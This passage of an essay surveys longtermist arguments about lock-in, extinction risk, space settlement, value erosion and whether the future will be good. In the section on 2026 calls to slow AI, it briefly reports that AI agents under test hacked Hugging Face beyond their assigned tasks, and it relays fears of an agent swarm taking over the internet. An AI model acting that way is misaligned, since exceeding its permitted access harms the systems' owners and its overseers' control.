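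Designed values could also halt moral progress in a democracy. The physicist Max Planck suggested that new scientific ideas prevail partly because their opponents die and a new generation grows up with the ideas. If morality changes in the same way, well-meaning parents who could choose their children's convictions might keep new moral ideas from taking hold. A religious zealot might also edit his own mind so that no evidence could make him doubt, and a political movement might expect its members to prove their loyalty by doing the same.

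### First claims on space

Wealth and territory have often changed hands on Earth, but they might change hands much less often in space if star systems are far easier to defend than to conquer. A group that started with 60% of star systems could then keep that share forever, except for any it sold or gave away. If the first group to reach a star system could keep it, most would go to whoever was powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the rich.

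This could happen soon after AGI arrives. MacAskill estimates that sending small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies would take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, though humanity is very far from capturing that much energy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that resources closer to Earth could provide about a billion times as much energy as the planet receives in sunlight, so they could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one without a war. It proposes delaying large-scale settlement and restricting claims beyond Earth.

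No one knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

### Fewer shocks from outside

Droughts, epidemics, inventions and simple mistakes have brought down many governments. Advanced AI could help rulers predict and prepare for such problems. Eventually there might be few important technologies left to discover, so rulers would no longer have to worry about the next one. A world government would have no foreign rivals either.

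Rulers would not need all this at the start. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to become secure for another 20, then another 40, and so on, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If their risk of losing power stays at 10% per stage, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and will eventually lose power. If the risk instead halves at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing it.

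The process could also preserve something good. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have done this. Their constitution has kept some liberal values in force for over two centuries, and machines might one day enforce those values for much longer. But there is no clear historical example of a regime whose risk of failure kept falling as the argument requires. The mechanisms make very long-lasting institutions plausible if AGI arrives and engineers can control it, though they are much weaker evidence that anyone will build such institutions.

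### How quickly do effects fade?

Tarsney models the opposite possibility, that later events steadily cancel the effects of what people do now. If someone prevents humanity's extinction today, a war may still wipe out humanity in 5,000 years. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and built its own civilisation. After either event, the original act makes no difference to whether a civilisation exists. Tarsney calls such events "exogenous nullifying events".

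If such events occur at an average rate of r a year, the chance that a difference lasts t years is e^(−rt). At one event every 10,000 years, a difference has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years but only about a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. He estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that spending it on reducing extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by only two in 100 trillion, a figure he considers far too pessimistic. If people never settle other star systems, reducing extinction risk does more good only if nullifying events happen less than about once every 83 million years. If people spread through the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, the future contains far more people, and reducing extinction risk does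 more good even if nullifying events happen once every 7,400 years.

Tarsney also considers more generous assumptions, in which $1 million reduces the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system eventually supports 100 times as much value as it does today. Preventing extinction then does more good even if a nullifying event happens every 170 years and nobody settles the stars.

Uncertainty about the rate of nullifying events also makes long-lasting effects more likely. If there is a 90% chance that one such event happens every thousand years and a 10% chance that none ever happens, today's difference still has about a 10% chance of surviving for 100,000 years, almost all of it from the second case. Tarsney acknowledges that the argument for focusing on the far future may therefore depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. Some philosophers doubt that such probabilities should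 decide what we do.

MacAskill disagrees with people who assume that extinction is the only change whose effects would last, because others might take humanity's place. He thinks another species on Earth would probably do so if other mammals survived, and he gives aliens about a 50% chance of eventually settling this part of the universe if nobody on Earth does. If both chances were 50%, the chance of a replacement would be 75%. If these successors were as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth 75% less than it first seems.

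Tarsney's model and the lock-in argument are compatible. If machines could enforce a society's values indefinitely, the rate of nullifying events for those values would fall close to zero, and we could learn little about that rate from how often past societies changed.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from household materials. If only one person in ten million wanted to destroy a city, today's population would include about 800 such people. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large facilities, but physicists couldn't have known that before they studied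 the problem.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

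Bostrom's comparison of inventing to drawing balls from an urn is imperfect, because people can choose which research to pursue, and some inventions protect against others. But a defence may come too late, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Bostrom examines two remedies: extremely effective policing, perhaps with constant surveillance of everyone, and much stronger global governance. Either could prevent a disaster but could also help a tyrant rule forever.

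### Does the future become safe?

Ord hopes the danger is temporary. In *The Precipice* he puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and he argues that humanity could become much safer if its wisdom caught up with its power. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a dangerous period the "time of perils".

*High risk, low reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, calculates how the expected length of humanity's future depends on whether extinction risk falls. If the risk is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive another (1 − r)/r centuries on average. At a risk of one in six, that is five centuries. If the risk is one in six this century but 0.01% in every later one, the average is about 8,300 centuries. Anyone who believes both that humanity is in great danger and that an immense future is at stake therefore has to expect the risk to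 fall sharply.

If the risk is the same every century, making one century safer achieves little. At 20% a century, humanity can expect to last five centuries in total if it survives this one, including this one. Halving this century's risk to 10% therefore adds half a century on average. At 2% a century, the expected total is 50 centuries, so halving this century's risk to 1% also adds half a century. Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century on average in either case.

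The result is very different if the danger ends soon. In one of Thorstad's examples, the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 0.01% afterwards. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, then has these effects:

| Length of the dangerous period | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160 centuries |
| 5 centuries | 82 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 27 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 3 centuries |
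| 50 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, precautions are well worth taking. If it lasts a year, the person is almost certain to die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

His calculations count each century as equally valuable, but later centuries might contain more people or better lives. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and the risk stays at 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the reduction is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. At a constant risk of 0.2%, these values rise to 50 and 49,950 times the value of the present century. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable, but the reduction is still worth far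 more if the risk is low.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a sharp fall in risk. Going from one in six to 0.01% would cut the risk by a factor of nearly 1,700. But if a country with 5% of the world's people started to care about everyone, preventing extinction would become at most 20 times as important to it. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety, as many have done to reduce pollution. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety research can create its own risks. For example, a system that could deflect asteroids away from Earth might also steer one towards it. Settling Mars would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only about one in 10,000 a century.

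Thorstad sets aside another possibility, that AI could end the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every threat. This may be the most plausible way for the risk to fall that much, and it is also a form of lock-in. An optimist who expects civilisation to last for millions of years must therefore expect something to become nearly permanent, even if it is only peace and the means of enforcing it. Without a lasting fall in risk, there is little reason for optimism, because at a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity has about a 0.01% chance of surviving another 5,000 years.

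### Is this the most influential time in history?

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history. MacAskill was sceptical in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). If humanity lasts a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries, and one picked at random has only a 0.01% chance of being the most influential. He thought only very strong evidence could overcome such a low starting probability. Later generations will also know more, so they may be better placed to improve the future even if they have fewer chances.

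Ord objected that the early centuries should start with a higher probability of being decisive, because some events can happen only once. His point holds even if each century with the necessary technology has the same 10% chance of settling the future, provided no earlier one has done so. The first such century then has a 10% chance of being decisive, the tenth about 4%, and the hundredth about 0.0003%.

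Economic growth is another reason to think the present is unusual. Thorstad calculates that if output per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 11,000 years. Since that seems impossible, rapid growth can last for only a small part of a long future. But a period of unusually fast change need not have an unusual influence on the long run, because later upheavals could undo its effects.

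The dispute over whether this century is the most influential is less important than it sounds, because this century could matter enormously even if the next one matters more, and people alive now can act only in their own time. MacAskill's later estimate that a third of the variance will disappear this century is compatible with his doubt that it is the most influential.

### Many decisions, made slowly

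In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the idea that a few decisions could settle the long-run future. They expect AI to transform society over decades, roughly as electricity and the internet did. Better AI methods do not change much until companies turn them into useful products and organisations adapt to those products. Factories took decades to gain the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads this way, thousands of hospitals, courts and businesses will decide how to use it, and they can learn from each other's mistakes.

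Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few hands because they think this would create single points of failure. Their argument is a useful corrective to the assumption that a new capability changes the world as soon as it is announced.

But some dangers can arise before AI is widely adopted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI development. Hospitals may take years to trust an AI system, but it could break into their computers before then. The companies that build AI can also adopt it much faster than other organisations. Even gradual change could lead to a situation that is hard to reverse, although people would have many more chances to notice where it was heading.

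In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen accepts that progress may produce "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for doing enormous harm. He thinks it is foolish for optimists to ignore this possibility, and that wise optimists help safety advance along with capability. This kind of optimism is a reason to act rather than a prediction that things will go well.

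### The calls to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also written as though humanity were entering a time of perils. In January 2026 he described a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow improvements in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up.

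Amodei gave two main reasons for a slowdown. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what they could do beyond their assigned tasks. Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat* reports that Amodei worried a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He believed that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

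Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek wider agreements that include China. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the risk of disaster depends heavily on what developers and governments do, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

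This is a clear example of the view that a few organisations could change the long-run future within a few years. But Amodei's examples differ in how long their effects would last. He warns that a swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible, but it is less than 1% of the world's annual output, and the economy could recover. An extra year or two would matter to the distant future mainly if it helped prevent something permanent, such as humanity losing control of AI.

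The delay would also have a downside. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so even a one-year delay, though negligible on the scale of the long-run future, might mean that some people die waiting for treatments.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that decisions about AI matter, that a commercial race is dangerous, and that nothing about AI's future is inevitable. But he objects to who makes those decisions, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

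Even a small number of decision-makers may be unable to agree. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported the Anthropic CEO's call for the AI industry to slow down and promised to admit outside evaluators too. But Devor cites a report that Altman had told employees he worried competitors would not want to coordinate. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, though Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". If a slowdown needed five actors, and each independently had an 80% chance of keeping to it, the chance that all five would do so is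 about a third.

### A wider range of futures

If a few decisions settle the future, very good and very bad outcomes both become more likely. Imagine that the future's value is the number of successes among 100 independent decisions, each with an even chance of going well. The total will be between 40 and 60 about 96% of the time. If one decision with the same odds settled everything, the value would be either 0 or 100, but the average would still be 50.

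Having fewer decisions can improve the chance of a mostly-great future, which needs a value of at least 50. If each decision goes well 40% of the time, that chance is about 3% with 100 decisions and 40% with one. If each goes well 60% of the time, going from 100 decisions to one lowers the chance from about 98% to 60%. People who think humanity usually chooses well therefore have more to lose from leaving the outcome to a few decisions than people who think it usually chooses badly.

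The pessimists' argument is stronger if bad outcomes are more likely than good ones to be permanent. This could be true because a good society may need constant protection, while extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it. Suppose each century brings a 3% chance of a permanently good future and a 1% chance of a permanently bad one. The chance that the permanent outcome will be good is then 75%. But if only the bad outcome can be permanent, and its chance remains 1% per century, it is certain to happen eventually.

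Optimists might therefore want to make a few protections permanent, such as a ban on seizing power, and leave later generations free to change everything else. Even then, the people who wrote the protections would be deciding something for everyone who came after them.

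## Will people who want a good future be the ones who shape it?

If a few people or institutions settle much of the long-run future, how good it is will depend heavily on what they want. In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that this favours the optimists, because people sometimes do good things for their own sake but rarely do bad things for their own sake. The people behind history's worst atrocities mostly wanted something else, such as power, and caused the suffering as a means or a side effect. Even sadists may partly want status. He concludes that a eutopia is much more likely than its opposite, an anti-eutopia.

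MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that a near-best future is not hard to imagine. People would deal with the main risks, spend a long time working out what is best, and then try to achieve it. An anti-eutopia, he said, would need rulers who loved suffering as an ideal and tried to produce as much of it as possible. His interviewer, Wiblin, added that such people would struggle to cooperate, because they would have to exempt each other from their sadism.

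MacAskill expects an enormous number of possible futures to have a value close to zero, some slightly good and some slightly bad. He thinks the average is positive because very good futures are much more likely than very bad ones. He finds this argument powerful, though he warns that all arguments about whether the future will be good are fairly weak evidence. He accepts that the worst possible future would be worse than the best would be good. If it were ten times as bad as the best is good, the best would have to be more than ten times as likely for the two together to raise the expected value.

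### The futures in between

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, accept that people rarely pursue bad outcomes for their own sake. But they point out that comparing the two most extreme futures reveals little about the ones in between. Even if a eutopia is much more likely than an anti-eutopia, the most likely future might be moderately bad.

Suppose a near-best future worth 95 has a 1% chance and an anti-eutopia worth −100 has a 0.01% chance. The first adds 0.95 to the expected value and the second subtracts 0.01. But if all other futures are worth −1 on average, they subtract about 0.99, which makes the total slightly negative. MacAskill's claim that most futures have a value close to zero is consistent with this, since −1 is close to zero.

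The result changes if a near-best future is more likely. With a 10% chance of a near-best future and a 0.1% chance of an anti-eutopia, the remaining futures would have to be worth less than about −10 on average for the expected value to be negative. MacAskill's asymmetry is the same in both cases, so the result depends mostly on the separate question of how likely a near-best future is.

### Suffering as a by-product

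Most people who run factory farms don't want animals to suffer. They want to sell cheap meat, and the animals suffer as a result. People could also cause suffering on a far larger scale without anyone wanting it.

Persson and Savulescu think such harm is likely because harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill many people by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone can save as many on an ordinary day. A body or an ecosystem works only while many parts work together, so damage to one part can ruin the whole. People also favour themselves and those close to them, and may accept great harm to strangers for smaller benefits to their own side, with wishful thinking helping them overlook the harm.

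They add that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but nothing that could do a comparable amount of good. This seems too strong, since vaccination wiped out smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the 20th century. But the vaccination campaign took many years and needed help from nearly every country, whereas a large nuclear war could kill as many people within weeks.

Destruction is easy, but accidents and wars would more often leave the world empty or poor than full of suffering. A war that killed everyone would be catastrophic but far from an anti-eutopia, and Persson and Savulescu accept that the end of civilisation would not be the worst possible outcome. Suffering on a vast scale requires a vast number of living minds, and somebody has to keep them alive, as farmers do with chickens because chickens are profitable. Persson and Savulescu's argument is therefore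 more convincing about futures of near-zero value than about strongly negative ones, except where misery is useful to someone.

Even if most people are indifferent to suffering, those who care might pay to prevent it. MacAskill gave 80,000 Hours the example of one group that wants great monuments in its honour and another that wants the workers who build them to be happy. If the first group owned 90% of the world's resources and keeping the workers happy added 1% to the cost of its monuments, the second group could pay the extra cost with 0.9% of the world's resources, less than a tenth of its own share. A fairly small number of altruists could then prevent most of the suffering that indifferent people would otherwise cause.

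Something like this happened when Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to go on working for their former owners, largely without pay, until 1838. Trade can end an abuse, but the terms depend on who has the power to bargain. Trade can also fail to end an abuse that people could afford to stop, as it has with factory farming.

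Bargaining creates another danger, because someone who knows that altruists will make concessions to prevent suffering could threaten to cause it. That person would plan suffering without valuing it for its own sake, so MacAskill's asymmetry does not protect against such threats.

MacAskill has a further reason to expect little suffering as a by-product. Until recently, nearly all conscious beings were animals that could do little to improve their circumstances. He estimates that fish account for about 80% of all the years vertebrates have lived, and humans for less than 0.001%. He thinks most beings in the distant future will be able to reason, plan and look after their own interests, as humans can, and that their lives will be reasonably good because they will want them to be. This would be a large improvement, but it depends on nobody creating huge numbers of digital minds that can think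 well but have no say in how others treat them.

### When good intentions go wrong

Mao's government launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to make China prosperous, and tens of millions of people starved. Persson and Savulescu expect accidental harm to become more common as technology grows more powerful, because the combined effects of billions of people's actions spread across the world and far into the future. There are many more ways to damage a complicated society than to improve it, so they think unforeseen effects will usually be bad.

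In the same 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill argued that a goal generally becomes more likely if someone is carefully trying to achieve it. He cited forecasting, where people can check their predictions, as evidence that careful reasoning leads to more true beliefs than false ones. That is a good reason to expect well-meaning people to do better than chance, but it is less reassuring if a single mistake could do more harm than many successes could make up for.

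Some people also cause suffering on purpose because they think it is right. Persson and Savulescu warn that humans have a great capacity for anger and may take excessive revenge on those who harm them. Someone who believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer could cause enormous misery in the name of justice. The asymmetry concerns what people believe to be good, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. Forethought notes that people with very different worldviews already value health, wealth and autonomy, but doubts this is strong evidence that they would eventually agree about what is best.

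### Will patient people inherit the future?

Good intentions would matter less if the people who had them kept losing power to people who didn't. In his 2013 blog post *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that natural selection doesn't guarantee this, even though selfish people can use everything they have to get ahead while generous people give some of it away. He expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

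Christiano argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has reasons to survive, acquire resources and resist attack, whatever they want the future to contain. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will not let a rival fill it with copies of himself. Despite their different goals, the two will behave in much the same way until the competition is over. Both will do better than people who prefer to spend their resources now, so natural selection would favour patience rather than selfishness.

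Christiano has to explain why the people who care most about the future have not already come to shape it. Animals follow urges and habits instead of planning for distant goals, so evolution has favoured those whose urges lead them to multiply. Humans plan further ahead but pass on their values unreliably. Children disagree with their parents, and the views of new staff gradually change what a charitable foundation does. If people could design successors, such as machines, with exactly the values they wanted, those who cared most about the future could keep their influence across generations.

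Patient people could eventually own much of the world's wealth even if patience makes their wealth grow only slightly faster. Suppose patient altruists own 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. The ratio of their wealth to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of e^(0.01t) over t years. They own half of all wealth when e^(0.01t) reaches 99, which takes ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years.

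| Years from now | Altruists' share of wealth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 6.9% |
| 460 | 50% |
| 920 | 99% |

If these altruists' wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, giving away 1% of it each year to help people who are alive now would cancel the whole advantage. They must also choose their heirs well. Over a 30-year generation, the extra growth makes them about 35% richer relative to everyone else, so their share would shrink if more than about 26% of their wealth passed to heirs with ordinary values in each generation.

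They also need to keep what they save, and patience is much less useful if a ruler can take their savings by force. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries and by the 1530s owned around a quarter of the country's landed wealth. Henry VIII closed them all within about five years and took their property.

Even if patient people win, Christiano's forecast is less utopian than it first seems. He expected humanity's long-term interests, after successful bargaining, to be perhaps ten times worse than his own values by his own standards, but probably not a thousand times worse. If a future shaped by his values were worth 100, one ten times worse would be worth 10, which is mediocre. He also suspected that altruists would produce most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large numbers of happy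 beings.

### Patient fanatics

People who want to shape the distant future may not want it to be good. Crawford (2024) divides Christiano's argument into three premises and challenges each in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing future suffering. The premises are that people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it, that their values are fairly good, and that they will succeed in making the future good if they are in charge.

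Crawford's main objection is to the second premise. Religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists have all cared a great deal about what later generations would be like. He models the competition between groups with the replicator equation, a formula from evolutionary game theory. If a group makes up a share x of the population, its share changes at the rate x(f − f̄), where f is the rate at which the group spreads and f̄ is the population's average rate, so its share grows only while it spreads faster than average.

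In one of his examples, patient altruists start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while fanatics start with only 0.2% but spread at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at 1. At first the altruists grow quickly, because nearly everyone they compete with is impatient. Their share peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics make up about half of the population. The average rate then rises above 1.5, and the altruists decline.

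Crawford accepts that no fanatical group is likely to spread faster than altruists forever. People may find impartial concern for others more appealing than fanaticism, and altruists may be better at using technology. But fanatics often gain followers quickly, as the Nazis did in the 1930s, when people are frightened or want a strong group identity. They may also be more willing to use new technology in drastic ways. Altruists may gain influence through better judgement and willingness to compromise, but fanatics may seize power and silence their opponents.

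Another of his examples is more encouraging. Ten fanatical groups start with 9.5% of the population each, and altruists have the remaining 5%. At any time, one fanatical group is booming at a rate of 2 while the other nine spread at 0.8. The altruists spread at a steady 1.5, so they never have the fastest-growing movement, but they eventually outnumber the fanatics because each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over the full cycle. Movements that thrive in a crisis and fade afterwards therefore lose in the long run, unless they lock in their power while they are ahead.

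The first premise is doubtful too. Altruists who think carefully about the distant future know how much they could get wrong, including about morality, so they may hesitate to do anything drastic or irreversible. People with short-term aims may not hesitate, and they can still change the future greatly. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

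He disputes the third premise because altruists in sole control of AGI might fail to give it their values, or might succeed and later discover that those values were wrong. He also mentions the possibility of a disastrous war with aliens. He concludes that there is no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. His objections undermine Christiano's confidence, but they don't show that fanatics are likely to win. Fanatics also disagree with each other, so each group has reason to oppose the rest.

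### Competition without a winner

Perhaps nobody's values will shape the future. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition will gradually remove what people care about because those who give it up do better. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argues that evolution does not always lead towards more valuable forms of life. He describes scenarios in which it continues to produce complex and intelligent organisations but eventually eliminates every kind of being we care about. In one, minds that only work replace those that also spend time on play, art and love.

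Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which uses an ancient god to whom people sacrificed children as a metaphor for destructive competition, illustrates how this can happen. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1 a month unless it is filtered. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But if one owner switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699. The others then have a reason to copy him, and if they all do, they earn nothing.

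Something similar may have happened to humanity already. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming spread in the Stone Age. A given area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers usually won when the two fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than the people they replaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi disagrees, because no one chose it for humanity.

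Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. Farming made life worse for many generations, but without it there would have been no writing, modern medicine or large cities. This gives optimists some comfort, although most of the benefits took about 10,000 years to arrive, and the next such change may not turn out as well.

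Digital minds could evolve much faster than farming societies did. Companies might copy the minds that worked hardest and delete the rest, and repeat this many times a year. Whales lost their hind legs because they no longer needed them, and digital minds might similarly lose any feelings or interests that did not help them compete. In the most extreme case, which Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might lose consciousness altogether, leaving a busy and technically brilliant civilisation with nobody to enjoy it.

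### What evolution would make people want

In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will simply value having more descendants, whether they are biological or artificial. So far, he writes, evolution has given humans a jumble of habits and desires that tended to produce descendants in the past. In new and varied environments, a mind that knew directly that it wanted descendants could work out the best way to have them.

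Government would not necessarily prevent this. Hanson argues that if a democratic world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people good at influencing that government, and that under a dictator it would favour those who pleased the dictator. The only solution he sees is to stop or greatly slow evolution, which would take a strong government over the whole of civilisation. He thinks such a civilisation would risk slowly rotting, and that preserving our values in this way isn't worth it. He later added that there might be stable arrangements in which having descendants also served other values, though these could be hard to maintain.

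Hanson and Christiano both start from natural selection, but they disagree about whether people can keep goals that do not help them compete. Christiano's patient altruists keep theirs by competing as hard as anyone else now and planning to create happy beings later. But if the competition never ends, they can never start creating those beings. If a group owned half of all wealth and spent just 0.1% of its wealth a year on something its rivals do without, its share would fall to about 27% after 1,000 years and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

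So on Christiano's argument, the altruists can do what they were saving for only once competition ends, or at least becomes much weaker. They must also still want to do it by then, but people who have spent thousands of years rewarding thrift and growth may come to value those for their own sake.

In more recent work, including *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), Hanson worries that competition between cultures is now too weak. In the past, there were thousands of small societies, and those with harmful customs often died out or copied their neighbours. Today there are fewer, larger cultures, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of their mistakes. Their values are also changing quickly. Hanson thinks these cultures are drifting towards customs that will not last, and he considers falling birth rates the clearest sign.

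If he is right, small groups with many children could eventually replace much of today's population. There are about 400,000 Amish people in North America, and their number doubles roughly every 20 years. If that continued for 200 years, there would be about 400 million. It probably won't, since birth rates could fall or more young people could leave. The Amish are also pacifists who look after their neighbours, so the values that spread fastest are not always ruthless. Trust and cooperation can help a group compete, and competition threatens these values only when someone can do better without them.

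### What could protect costly values?

Competition removes a value if keeping it makes people less successful, rivals can take over what those people lose, successors mostly inherit their predecessors' values, and this goes on long enough. Assadi identifies three situations that could stop the process, and surplus wealth can at least delay it.

The first is a world government, which could forbid profitable practices that nearly everyone regrets. Assadi suggests that countries might gradually hand over their powers, or that one might conquer the rest after a period of very fast growth. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and he speculates that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to 95%. The 95% figure is probably too high. If a country with 15% grew relative to the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, it would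 reach only about 75%, though that might still be enough to conquer the rest.

A world government would have to last a very long time. If it broke up after a million years and civilisation continued for a billion, it would have prevented uncontrolled competition for only a thousandth of that period. It would also risk the permanent tyranny that Caplan describes.

Rivals can sometimes limit competition without a government above them. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for where to start and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones and could see whether anyone cheated. Countries have also agreed to restrict chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

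Agreements are harder when breaking them would make one side permanently stronger. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed territory without fighting. The extra land may make the first country strong enough to come back for the rest. Even a treaty enforced by machines would require each country to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write software for checking nuclear warheads, and the software had to look correct but secretly accept fakes. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead.

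If defence had a lasting advantage over attack, agreements would be less necessary, because people could ignore their rivals without losing their independence. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most good land elsewhere, because farmers could not easily reach them. Star systems might offer similar protection if they are easy to defend. Over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will also carry groups of galaxies so far apart that they can no longer affect each other. Christiano's altruists could then safely start using the resources they had saved, if any had survived the competition.

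Surplus wealth is the main reason competition leaves people so much freedom today. Rich societies can afford art, pensions and nature reserves even if these do little to help them compete. Bostrom (2009) notes that the world economy had grown by about 3% a year over three decades while population grew by just over 1%, contrary to the economist Malthus's expectation that population growth would keep most people poor. Humans also have fewer children than they could raise, because evolution has not yet adapted us to modern conditions.

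Assadi warns that this may be a brief interlude. If there is a limit to how much wealth people can get from a fixed amount of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then push it back to subsistence. Digital minds could make the interlude much shorter. A population of them that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, far faster than any economy ever has.

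Assadi uses his three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. He assumes that this future is certain if there is no world government, no strong coordination between rivals and no strong advantage to defence, so its probability is at least the chance that all three are missing. If each has a 50% chance of existing even when the earlier ones don't, the minimum is 12.5%. For the minimum to fall below 1%, each would need about a 78% chance. These figures apply only if humanity avoids extinction and an AI takeover, and they are minimums only if nothing else can stop the erosion. Assadi leaves open how good or bad the resulting future would be.

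### Signs to look for

Some evidence about these conditions should appear long before the distant future does:

| Condition | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| World government | One state or alliance can enforce rules on all the others | Several powers remain able to defy any common rule |
| Coordination between rivals | Rivals can inspect each other's weapons and software, and keep agreements when cheating would pay | Each side abandons costly limits as soon as it falls behind |
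| Advantage to defence | Small groups stay independent without copying stronger neighbours | Attacking gets steadily cheaper compared with defending |
| Surplus wealth | Income per person keeps rising, counting any digital minds as people | Population grows faster than the economy |

The most useful evidence for assessing Christiano's argument would be whether people can create successors that keep their values. If copies of AI systems reliably kept the goals their makers gave them, patient groups would have an advantage that no family or foundation has had. That would be good news only if generous groups used this advantage at least as well as fanatical ones. Observers could also check whether tolerant movements keep their gains after a crisis and whether fanatical ones lose theirs.

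It would also help to know whether costly customs survive competition. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably make those countries less competitive. Such examples suggest that competition between countries is currently fairly weak, but they cover only a few decades. The group that spent 0.1% of its wealth a year on something its rivals did without would see its share of all wealth fall from 50% to only 48.8% after 50 years. Few people would notice that change, even though the same spending would leave the group with almost nothing after 10,000 years.

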